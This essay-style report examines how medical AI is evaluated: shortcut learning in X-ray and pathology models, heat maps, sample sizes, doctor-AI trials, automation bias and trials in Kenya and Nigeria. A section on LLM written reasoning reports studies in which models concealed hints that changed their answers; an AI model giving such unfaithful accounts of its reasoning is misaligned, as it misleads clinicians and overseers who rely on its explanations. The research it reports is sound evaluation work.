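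Testing on images from the original sources could not have revealed the problem. Suppose one model recognises disease in the lungs and is right 85% of the time, while another responds only to the style of the marker. If developers test both on images held back from training, the marker model will score 100%, because those images have the same two styles. At a hospital that uses one style for everybody, it will give every patient the same answer. A developer who chose the model with the higher score would choose the useless one, even with ten times as many test images from the same sources.

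Testing at another hospital would reveal the marker model's shortcut, but it can miss shortcuts that work at both hospitals. Networks can recognise a patient's sex from X-rays, even at new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network that detects only sex will predict the disease better than chance at both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

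These models probably harmed few patients. According to the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science (2021), DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests. But complete information on which hospitals had installed such models was unavailable. Several hospitals had installed one called COVID-Net, and it was unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research.

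More careful data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each trained to detect one kind of shortcut. They detected telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an X-ray collection compiled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. But other shortcuts may remain. Networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained on positive and negative images from the same Spanish region also did badly on images from elsewhere.

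### Recognising a patient's race from an X-ray

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone, which radiologists generally believed was almost impossible. On chest X-rays, the networks reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, even at hospitals that had supplied no training images. A model that used the patients' age, sex, diseases and body build reached only 0.65.

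The networks still did better than chance when the team shrank the X-rays to 4 × 4 pixels. They also remained accurate after a filter removed all recognisable anatomy. In *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), a preprint of the study, the team's own radiologists report that they could no longer tell that these images were X-rays.

A disease detector might use race to make diagnoses without anyone noticing. To test whether a detector contains information about race, researchers took a network they had trained only to find disease, froze it, and trained a small add-on to predict race from its internal numbers. The add-on had an AUC of 0.86 for identifying Black patients. This shows that the network had picked up information about race, but not that it used that information to diagnose disease.

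Later studies suggest that the risk varies a lot between models. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained a disease detector with several precautions, such as using only frontal X-rays, and a similar add-on reached an AUC of just 0.64. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports values from 0.68 to 0.78 for three encoders.

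Some of the racial signal in medical images has little to do with the organ doctors want to examine. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that the signal in heart MRI scans was mostly outside the heart, in places such as the fat under the skin. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that race predictions from heart ultrasound did not generalize well between institutions.

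In a 2024 study summarised by Everyday AI, an MIT team reported that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest gaps in accuracy between groups. This suggests that the models were using demographic shortcuts, but the correlation doesn't prove it.

Testing for errors in each group gets closer to what matters to patients and doesn't require knowing how the model works. Lotfinia and colleagues did this with 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. Within each hospital, they found no statistically significant difference between race groups in any model's AUC. But each model used one alarm threshold for everyone, and at that threshold false-alarm rates differed significantly between race groups for 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding.

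The same pattern appeared with an untrained encoder, so it doesn't depend on an encoder having learned to recognise race. Developers might be able to reduce the gap by adjusting the threshold for each group, although the study didn't test this. They would need to know patients' race, which only two of the study's six chest X-ray collections recorded.

### Is a good trial enough?

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) argues that medicine shouldn't demand explanations from AI that it doesn't demand from other treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors use these drugs because there is good evidence that patients benefit. On this view, a system that has proved accurate and reliable in careful tests may be worth using even if nobody can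 explain its answers.

A convincing explanation can also be wrong. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because these were linked to sudden death. But in a trial reported in 1989, more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

The main reply to London is that a model's behaviour can change with the equipment that produces its input, whereas a lithium tablet contains the same substance in every hospital. This is a serious problem in pathology, where laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten large models that developers use as a starting point for cancer detectors. The models' internal numbers were a more accurate guide to which hospital supplied a sample than to the type of cancer, so classifiers built on these models tended to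 confuse different cancers from the same hospital.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later comparison of 20 such models, none of which was fully robust. Correcting both the stain colours and the models' internal numbers did not eliminate the loss of performance at other hospitals.

Newer methods reduce the problem. Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, report consistent improvements across several models, including without data from the new hospital. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also reports more robust results for every model tested, with scores approaching 0.9 on an index where 1 means fully robust.

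If a vendor's software update replaces the model after a trial, the trial is only indirect evidence about the new version.

London's argument still seems right for the version and the hospitals tested in a trial, because a benefit is no less real when nobody can explain it. It is harder to know where else to expect that benefit. Doctors know some of the reasons a drug works differently in different patients, such as weak kidneys causing it to build up in the body, but few people would have guessed that the lettering on an X-ray could change a diagnosis. Hospitals therefore have good reason to test a model on their own patients and repeat the test after changing a scanner. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* includes a lead researcher's further advice to train models on local data whenever there is enough.

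### Heat maps and models that people can read

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer. In the COVID-19 study, heat maps often highlighted the side markers, which gave the team the idea of swapping them. This is a good use of heat maps because the team looked for a pattern across many images and then tested it.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, who also worked on the race study, argued with two colleagues in 2021 that such after-the-fact explanations can't justify a decision about a single patient. Suppose a network classifies an image as pneumonia and the heat map highlights the lower right lung. The network may have responded to an infected patch, a rib or the contrast there, and the heat map doesn't show which. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia may assume it was the patch. Ghassemi and her colleagues consider thorough testing a better safeguard, though they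 accept that explanations can help developers find faults.

Experiments support their doubts. Arun and colleagues tested eight heat-map methods on chest X-rays in 2021, and each failed at least one check. One check was whether the map changed when the team scrambled the network's learned numbers. A map that stays the same can't be showing what the network learned. Heat maps can also be incomplete. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the regions that the maps highlighted, the networks predicted patients' race less well but still had AUCs of at least 0.67.

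Gitau argues that showing what a model responds to doesn't show how far to trust its answer. He suggests that models report well-calibrated probabilities and leave uncertain cases to an expert. If a model gives a 52% chance that a borderline cell is a plasma cell, that figure is probably more useful to a specialist than a coloured patch showing what the model responded to.

Another option is to use a model simple enough to read. In a 1990s project on the risk of dying from pneumonia, a rule-based model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk. This was true in the hospital records because doctors tended to send these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home could have killed people. The researchers spotted the rule because they could read it. They decided not to use a more accurate neural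 network on patients because it might have learned the same rule, or something worse, without their noticing. More test data from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed the problem, since the rule made predictions more accurate there.

Readable models work best when each input has a meaning of its own, such as age or blood pressure. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that they often perform as well as opaque models on such data, in which case there is little reason to use an opaque one. But an X-ray consists of many thousands of pixels that mean nothing individually, so a simple formula is unlikely to interpret it well. A hospital may then have to choose between an opaque model and a less accurate readable one.

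### Does an LLM's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

LLMs can write out their reasons in plain language, but these may not be the real basis for an answer, because the model generates them just as it generates the answer. They can also be convincing but flawed, as in Microsoft's stress tests. This matters because US rules exempt some advice software from regulation as a medical device only if clinicians can review the basis for its advice.

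Investigators can test a model's written reasoning by changing the question. Suppose a model correctly recommends cephalexin for a pregnant woman with a urinary infection, but switches to ciprofloxacin when they ask again and add that a professor favours it. If its reasoning discusses only the bacteria, it has left out the professor's preference, which changed the answer.

Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran tests of this kind in 2025 with general-knowledge and science questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

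The same year, Matton and colleagues altered individual facts about the patient in medical exam questions and measured how much each change affected a model's answers. They then compared these effects with the facts presented as important in the model's explanations. Some explanations were misleading about which facts had influenced the answer.

The written reasons can still be useful, because a doctor can check whether they are correct. If a model writes that ciprofloxacin is a poor choice in pregnancy, that is true even if the model reached its answer some other way. But the doctor shouldn't assume that the model will apply the same reason to the next pregnant patient. Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better or worse.

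### How many cases an outside test needs

When evaluators can't inspect how a system works, they have to estimate how often it makes serious errors by counting them. Even a test with no errors leaves some doubt. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, known as the 95% upper limit:

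(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A system that makes no serious errors in 300 cases could therefore still make one in every 100. Ruling out lower rates takes many more cases, and a single error during the test raises the number further:

| Serious-error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

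If a clinician needs five minutes to check each answer, checking 30,000 cases takes 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A serious error rate of 1 in 10,000 may still be too high for a popular chatbot, since it would mean 100 such errors in a million medical conversations.

A low average error rate can also hide a high rate in one group. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* measured how often a model reported no finding on X-rays that had one. The rate differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

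To rule out a serious error rate of 1 in 10,000 separately for every combination of four race groups, two sexes and four age bands, evaluators would need 32 sets of 30,000 cases, or 960,000. Existing collections are far too small. Lotfinia and colleagues had more than 700,000 images, but only 552 of their test patients with chest X-rays were recorded as Hispanic or Latino. Even if a model made no serious errors on these patients, its error rate in this group could be as high as 1 in 184. Counting their 2,180 X-rays instead would make the result look more certain than it is, because images of the same person aren't independent.

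The calculation also assumes that future patients resemble those in the test. The marker model could pass a test on 30,000 X-rays from its original sources and still fail on its first day at a new hospital. After the system is updated, evaluators can't simply add new cases to the old total, because the earlier cases tested a different system.

Safeguards that people can read can reduce the work of checking an AI system. If a separate program blocks every prescription above a fixed dose, an engineer can check that rule by reading its code, which is much quicker than reviewing 30,000 prescriptions.

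## What changes when a doctor or a patient uses the system?

A doctor may reject an AI system's correct diagnosis or accept a wrong one, and a patient may leave out the most important symptom. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Rethinking radiology AI benchmarks* that evaluators should treat the person and the system as one unit and test whether they do better together than either does alone. This comparison requires results for the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

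### Doctors with AI, doctors without it, and AI alone

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six unpublished cases based on real patients. Half, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The graders didn't know who had used GPT-4.

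A second trial with the same lead author, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), gave 92 physicians five cases about managing a patient's tests and treatment. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, tested an early version of Google's AMIE on 302 difficult published cases. Twenty clinicians first listed possible diagnoses unaided, then revised their lists using either search and reference works or those plus AMIE. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* gives the main results of all three trials:

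| Trial | What the score measures | Doctors with usual resources | Doctors with AI as well | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *GPT-4 assistance*, 2025 | Management decisions | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Right diagnosis in the first ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In the 2024 trial, the 95% confidence interval for the benefit of GPT-4 ran from −4 to 8 points, which rules out a large improvement but not a modest one. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports a clearer gain in the management trial, 6.5 points with an interval from 2.7 to 10.2, though the doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

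AMIE improved doctors' lists of possible diagnoses more than their first choice. Their top diagnosis was right in 25.2% of cases with AMIE and 24.3% with search. The longer list is useful to a doctor who will test for several diseases, but much less useful to one who will treat the most likely disease straight away.

AI alone had the highest score every time, but its lead in the management trial was less than a point. GPT-4's 92% in the 2024 trial comes from only 18 answers, from three runs on each of six cases. The confidence interval for its lead over doctors with usual resources was 2 to 30 points. Doctors may also have lost points for leaving out obvious points, as in the experiments with o1-preview.

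The models in these trials date from 2023. On what appear to be the same five management cases, o1-preview scored about twice as high as GPT-4. The trials can't show whether doctors using a model that strong would do much better than 43% or would ignore much of its advice.

### Why doctors lost some of the AI's advantage

In the 2024 trial, the investigators tested GPT-4 alone with a prompt they had refined over several rounds. The doctors had to write their own prompts, and 9 of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had used it at most once before. Those who used it more than monthly seemed to benefit more, but the groups were too small to be sure.

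*Augmentation or erosion?* lists other explanations that Goh and colleagues proposed but the trial did not test, including doctors sticking to their first idea and dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted it.

*From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which a doctor and a customised GPT-4 each assessed a case, and the program then set out where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinicians gave theirs first, compared with 75% with conventional resources and 90% for the AI alone. Much of the loss in the 2024 trial may therefore have come from giving doctors a chatbot and leaving them to work out how to use it.

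In McDuff's study, doctors did not often abandon a correct diagnosis because of the AI's advice. After using the AI, AMIE, they added the correct diagnosis to their list in 73 cases and dropped it in 11. With search, they added it in 37 and dropped it in 12.

### Certified software that saved time

A trial called ALLIANCE, which Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues released as a preprint in August 2026, had a different result. It tested Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based program that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis, on difficult cases of joint and autoimmune disease. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), 82 physicians at seven hospitals diagnosed the cases unaided and then again with either the software or conventional search tools:

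| | With Prof. Valmed | With conventional tools |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right, unaided | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| First diagnosis right, with help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease* reports that the software was right in only 33.3% of cases even on its own. Unlike GPT-4 in the 2024 trial, it had no large advantage over the doctors. This weakens Yesil Science's interpretation that the model is capable but its ability gets lost when doctors use it.

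Saving nearly two minutes per case is worthwhile if accuracy stays the same. A doctor with 20 such cases would save about 37 minutes. However, the preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, and finding no difference in accuracy doesn't prove that there is none. The preprint also reports that some doctors relied too heavily on the software, which would matter more when the software is wrong.

### When members of the public ask

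Patients have a harder task than doctors because they may not know which facts are medically important. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios about someone with a health problem, and asked them to name conditions that might explain it and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use.

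| | LLMs alone | People using the LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The people with an LLM did no better on either measure than those who used their own sources.

Information was lost in both directions between the participants and the models. When the models received the whole scenario, they almost always named a relevant condition, but in conversation with a participant they did so only about two times in three. Many participants had left out important symptoms. Participants also left about half of the correct suggestions out of their final answers, partly because the models suggested wrong conditions too and the participants couldn't tell which to believe. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary on the study, adds that users didn't always act on correct advice.

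Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain in similar terms, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The participants were imagining an illness, and people with a real one might describe it more fully or take the answer more seriously. The three models date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions. But a developer can't show that by giving the new model the complete scenario, because the old models already did well on that test. Replacing the participants with an LLM that plays the patient doesn't solve the problem either, because the simulated patients did better than the human participants when Bean and colleagues tried it.

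### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led to a different answer. Investigators can measure it by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice.

Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of wrong advice in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed training in the use of AI. Every physician could consult an LLM's recommendations on six cases. For half of the physicians, the investigators had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who saw only correct advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points, averaged over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three cases with errors, the wrong advice lowered the score on each of them by about 28 points.

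This comparison probably overstates the harm, because the other group had correct advice instead of none. Suppose doctors score 70% on a case without help, 85% with good advice and 60% with bad advice. The experiment would show a gap of 25 points, although the bad advice lowered the score by only 10. A third group without AI would have separated the harm of bad advice from the benefit of good advice.

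Having a doctor check an AI's output is the usual safeguard against its mistakes, but automation bias weakens that safeguard. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) describes a specialist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid ultrasound, but an AI tool flags the cyst as probable cancer. The specialist can accept the AI's result, which may lead to a needless biopsy, or overrule it, which means documenting the reasons and taking the blame if the tool was right. Toro-Tobon argues that hospitals can't rely on doctors' checks as a failsafe, and that this arrangement moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors.

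### Losing skill

Doctors who work with AI may also get worse at working without it, which researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

In a 2025 study of four Polish centres that introduced such software, Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies in which doctors did not use it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

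A fall of six points could mean many missed adenomas, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that the software caused it. Even when doctors used the software in the later period, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before it was introduced. This suggests that something else may have changed too. Either the doctors' skill fell so fast that the software couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

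A randomised trial could tell these apart by giving some doctors the software for several months and then testing everyone without it. Whether deskilling matters also depends on how often doctors will have to work without the software, for example during a power cut or a cyberattack.

### Should doctors stay in the loop?

In August 2026, *JAMA* published an opinion article by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, his University of Pennsylvania colleague Abe Baker-Butler, the investor Vinod Khosla and Khosla's son Neal. It argues that AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors, with or without AI, in cognitive tasks such as diagnosing disease and choosing treatment. It also predicts that AI will be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

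The most relevant evidence summarised in *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) is a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but made results worse when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone, which suggests that the doctors added little, but not that they did harm.

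The reason a checker can do harm is arithmetical. Suppose a doctor corrects 40% of an AI's mistakes but also changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones. For 1,000 patients:

| AI alone is right in | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after the doctor's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 cases | 80 | 16 | 864 |
| 950 cases | 20 | 19 | 951 |
| 990 cases | 4 | 20 | 974 |

In general, the review helps only if

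(1 − a) × c > a × s

where a is the AI's accuracy, c the share of its mistakes that the doctor corrects and s the share of its right answers that the doctor spoils. As the AI improves, it leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. Emanuel makes this argument in words in an interview with Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*.

But c and s aren't fixed. A hospital could lower s by letting doctors overrule the AI only when they have information it lacks, such as how a patient looks when getting worse. The sum also counts every error equally. If the four corrected mistakes were fatal doses and the 20 spoiled answers were unnecessary blood tests, the review would be well worth doing.

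Some of the article's other evidence is weaker. It compares OpenAI's o3, whose first diagnosis was right in 60% of 377 complex cases, with 20 doctors who scored 15.9% on 302 of them. That matches the score of the doctors in McDuff's study before they could look anything up. With search, they reached 24.3%. The article uses the lower score, although o3 would still be far ahead of the higher one.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, disagrees with the conclusion. In June 2026 it adopted policies stating that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in the emergency department. According to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, he also replied that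 Emanuel "may be right about the tasks", but that medicine is more than a collection of tasks.

That argument is about what doctors are for, and it provides no evidence that a doctor's supervision improves an AI's decisions. Doctors' support for oversight doesn't provide that evidence either. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that in a survey by Sermo, a network for physicians, none of the respondents thought AI should manage routine decisions without oversight.

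The stronger objection, from the cardiologist Eric Topol, is that the studies behind the article weren't based on real-world medicine, so its claim "remains unproven". Emanuel accepts that few of them took place in real clinics. He attributes this to unresolved rules for regulation, liability and payment.

Both sides have something to gain. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has invested in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company that his son runs. According to a hostile opinion piece in The Medical Republic, Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. The AMA represents doctors, whose work and income are at stake. These interests don't make either argument wrong, but they are a good reason to want a test that neither side runs.

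### An experiment that could decide

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji asks for comparisons in real care that measure patients' health, their experience, safety and unintended harm. To settle whether AI alone does better than doctors using AI, a trial would need to assign patients at random to doctors without AI, doctors with AI, or AI alone with a doctor on call for emergencies. Both groups with AI would use the same model, and it would have to question the patients itself instead of receiving a doctor's summary.

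Investigators could start with a narrow task in which mistakes rarely cause sudden harm, such as adjusting medicines for high blood pressure. They would record each time a doctor overruled the AI and what happened next, to get real values for c and s. If patients did better with AI alone than with a doctor checking it, the argument in *JAMA* would be correct for that task; the opposite result would give the AMA the evidence it lacks.

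The trial would have to be large. If 4% of patients came to serious harm in one group and 3% in another, investigators would need about 5,300 patients in each group, or roughly 16,000 across all groups, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to decide in advance how doctors may use the AI, because a poorly designed workflow could worsen the results of doctors using AI and make AI alone look better by comparison.

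## Do better decisions lead to better health?

Two studies tested almost the same AI tool at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. One found an improvement in the quality of clinicians' decisions, but the other couldn't show an improvement in patient outcomes.

Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The tool, AI Consult, works inside the electronic record. Each time an officer finishes a field, such as the diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews the record so far and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer can ignore a yellow signal but has to read a red one before continuing. A red signal might appear when an officer prescribes an antibiotic to a patient who doesn't need it, but the officer still makes the decision.

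### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Staff from Penda and OpenAI ran the study. Independent physicians reviewed the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. When GPT-4.1 graded the visits instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%, so the difference was again larger with an LLM judge than with human experts.

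The tool prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits. That was a 13% reduction, which implies that the reviewers found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI. Yet when Penda phoned patients afterwards, only 4.3% of those treated without AI said they weren't feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those treated with AI. That difference could be due to chance.

Most of the errors therefore can't have stopped patients from feeling better soon afterwards. Many minor illnesses clear up whatever the treatment, and some errors, such as leaving high blood pressure untreated, cause harm years later.

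### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and included 9,347 of them in the main analysis. Research assistants, who didn't know which officers had the tool, phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A panel of family physicians then decided whether treatment had failed, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

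Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore didn't show that AI helped patients, but it didn't rule out a worthwhile benefit.

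The raw and adjusted results may point in opposite directions because the two groups of officers saw different shares of their patients at each clinic. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of those in the other group. Suppose AI cuts failures from 4% to 3% at a clinic with very sick patients and from 1% to 0.8% at another. If the AI group has 3,000 patients at the first clinic and 1,000 at the second, and the control group has the reverse, the overall failure rate will be about 2.5% with AI and 1.8% without, so AI will look harmful even though it helped at both clinics.

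The main analysis sensibly adjusted for this, but a result that changes direction with the adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the officers' notes higher in the AI group, and the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 71% higher. Some of this improvement may have been in the writing rather than the care, because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI group and 46% in the control group received correct antibiotic treatment, but both groups were small and the difference could easily be due to chance.

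Officers also left much of the advice unused. The experts judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 20% of them and ignored 23%. In 72% of cases, the experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified.

### How many patients a trial needs

The investigators had planned the study to detect a much larger effect, a fall in treatment failures from an expected 2% of patients without AI to 1% with it. They would probably have missed a reduction of a tenth, from 2.0% to 1.8%.

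For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with AI, and the chosen power and significance level determine the constant 7.85. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0177) ÷ 0.002², or about 73,000 patients per group.

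The formula assumes that patients are independent of one another. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information than a patient of a new officer would. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying the number of patients by 1.5:

| Fall in treatment failures | Patients per group, no clustering | Both groups together, with clustering |
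|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 6,900 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 32,000 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 219,000 |

The number of patients needed rises steeply as the difference shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Confirming even the five fewer failures per 1,000 that the trial estimated would require more than three times as many patients.

A small effect was also the most likely. If half of all treatment failures result from treatment errors and AI prevents 13% of those errors, failures would fall by about 6.5%, from 2.0% to 1.87%, an even smaller change than the one in the last row.

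Even a small effect can be worthwhile. Penda's clinics see over 1,000 patients a day, so reducing the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.8% would prevent about 700 failures a year. The language model cost four cents per patient in the trial, or about $20 per failure prevented, excluding the cost of installing and maintaining the tool.

### Surrogates or very large trials?

At the pace of the Kenyan trial, enrolling 219,000 patients would take more than five years, and GPT-4o would be obsolete by then. The investigators considered extending the trial to look for differences in hospital admissions and deaths, but decided against it after simulations suggested that this could require over 100,000 patients.

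A study that measures a surrogate, such as the number of errors in the notes, needs far fewer patients, because errors are common. But this surrogate's link to health is less well established than blood pressure's. Blood pressure is a good surrogate for some purposes because many drug trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. Nobody has shown that raising reviewers' ratings of a clinical note prevents a comparable amount of illness. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that better notes and plans may eventually lead to better health, but they acknowledge that this rests on assumptions about how care works.

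Investigators can also make an outcome trial smaller by choosing patients at higher risk of a poor outcome. If AI reduced the rate of poor outcomes from 20% to 18%, the relative benefit would be the same as in the fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, but the trial would need only about 6,000 patients per group before allowing for clustering. The result might not apply to people with coughs and rashes, but it would show whether the tool can help anyone.

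Researchers could also take outcomes from existing clinic records instead of phoning every patient. At Penda, these records would cover 219,000 patients in about seven months. However, they would miss patients who went to another hospital or died at home, whose outcomes matter most.

### Three judgements of the same plans in Nigeria

Reviewers who read notes may also disagree with doctors who have met the patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. An LLM then commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician at the clinic examined each patient separately and provided the treatment, so neither version of the plan affected the patient's care.

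The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the comments, and in 95% of visits they said the LLM had helped them provide better care. The investigators then compared the plans from before and after the comments in several ways. The on-site physicians rated both versions without being told which was which. Laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia showed whether the planned treatment for these conditions was right. Academic physicians, who had not met the patients, reviewed the plans for 59 of them:

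| Measure | Before AI comments | After | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan not fully appropriate, on-site physicians | 64% | 63% | No |
| Treatment didn't fit the laboratory result | 7.4% | 7.0% | No |
| Plan not fully appropriate, academic reviewers (59 patients) | 63% | 48% | Yes |
| Plan not fully appropriate, on-site physicians (same 59) | 93% | 90% | No |

The academic reviewers saw a large improvement, but the physicians who had treated the same patients saw little or none. The 59 patients weren't typical. The investigators chose them because the on-site physicians had given the first plan a very bad rating or had rated the two versions very differently. This selection helps explain the 93%, but not why the two groups of physicians disagreed about the effect of AI.

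The disagreement seems to come mostly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM prompted the health workers to do more about it, and the academics gave a higher estimate of the harm this would prevent than the on-site physicians did. The academics had more training and may have been better at judging long-term risks. But the on-site physicians had talked to the patients, and may have known that some of them wouldn't keep taking the tablets.

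The laboratory tests can't settle that dispute because they covered other conditions, but they did show that the LLM's advice on testing was poor. After its comments, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. For example, they added 27 anaemia tests, and only one was positive.

The tests found a urinary infection in about 4% of the patients eligible for a urine test and anaemia in 11% of those eligible for a blood test. The on-site physicians had failed to order a test for about four in five of the infections and nine in ten of the anaemia cases, so a plan that resembled theirs more closely was not necessarily better. Since no patient received the care in either plan, the study can't show which plan would have led to better health.

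### Breast screening in Sweden

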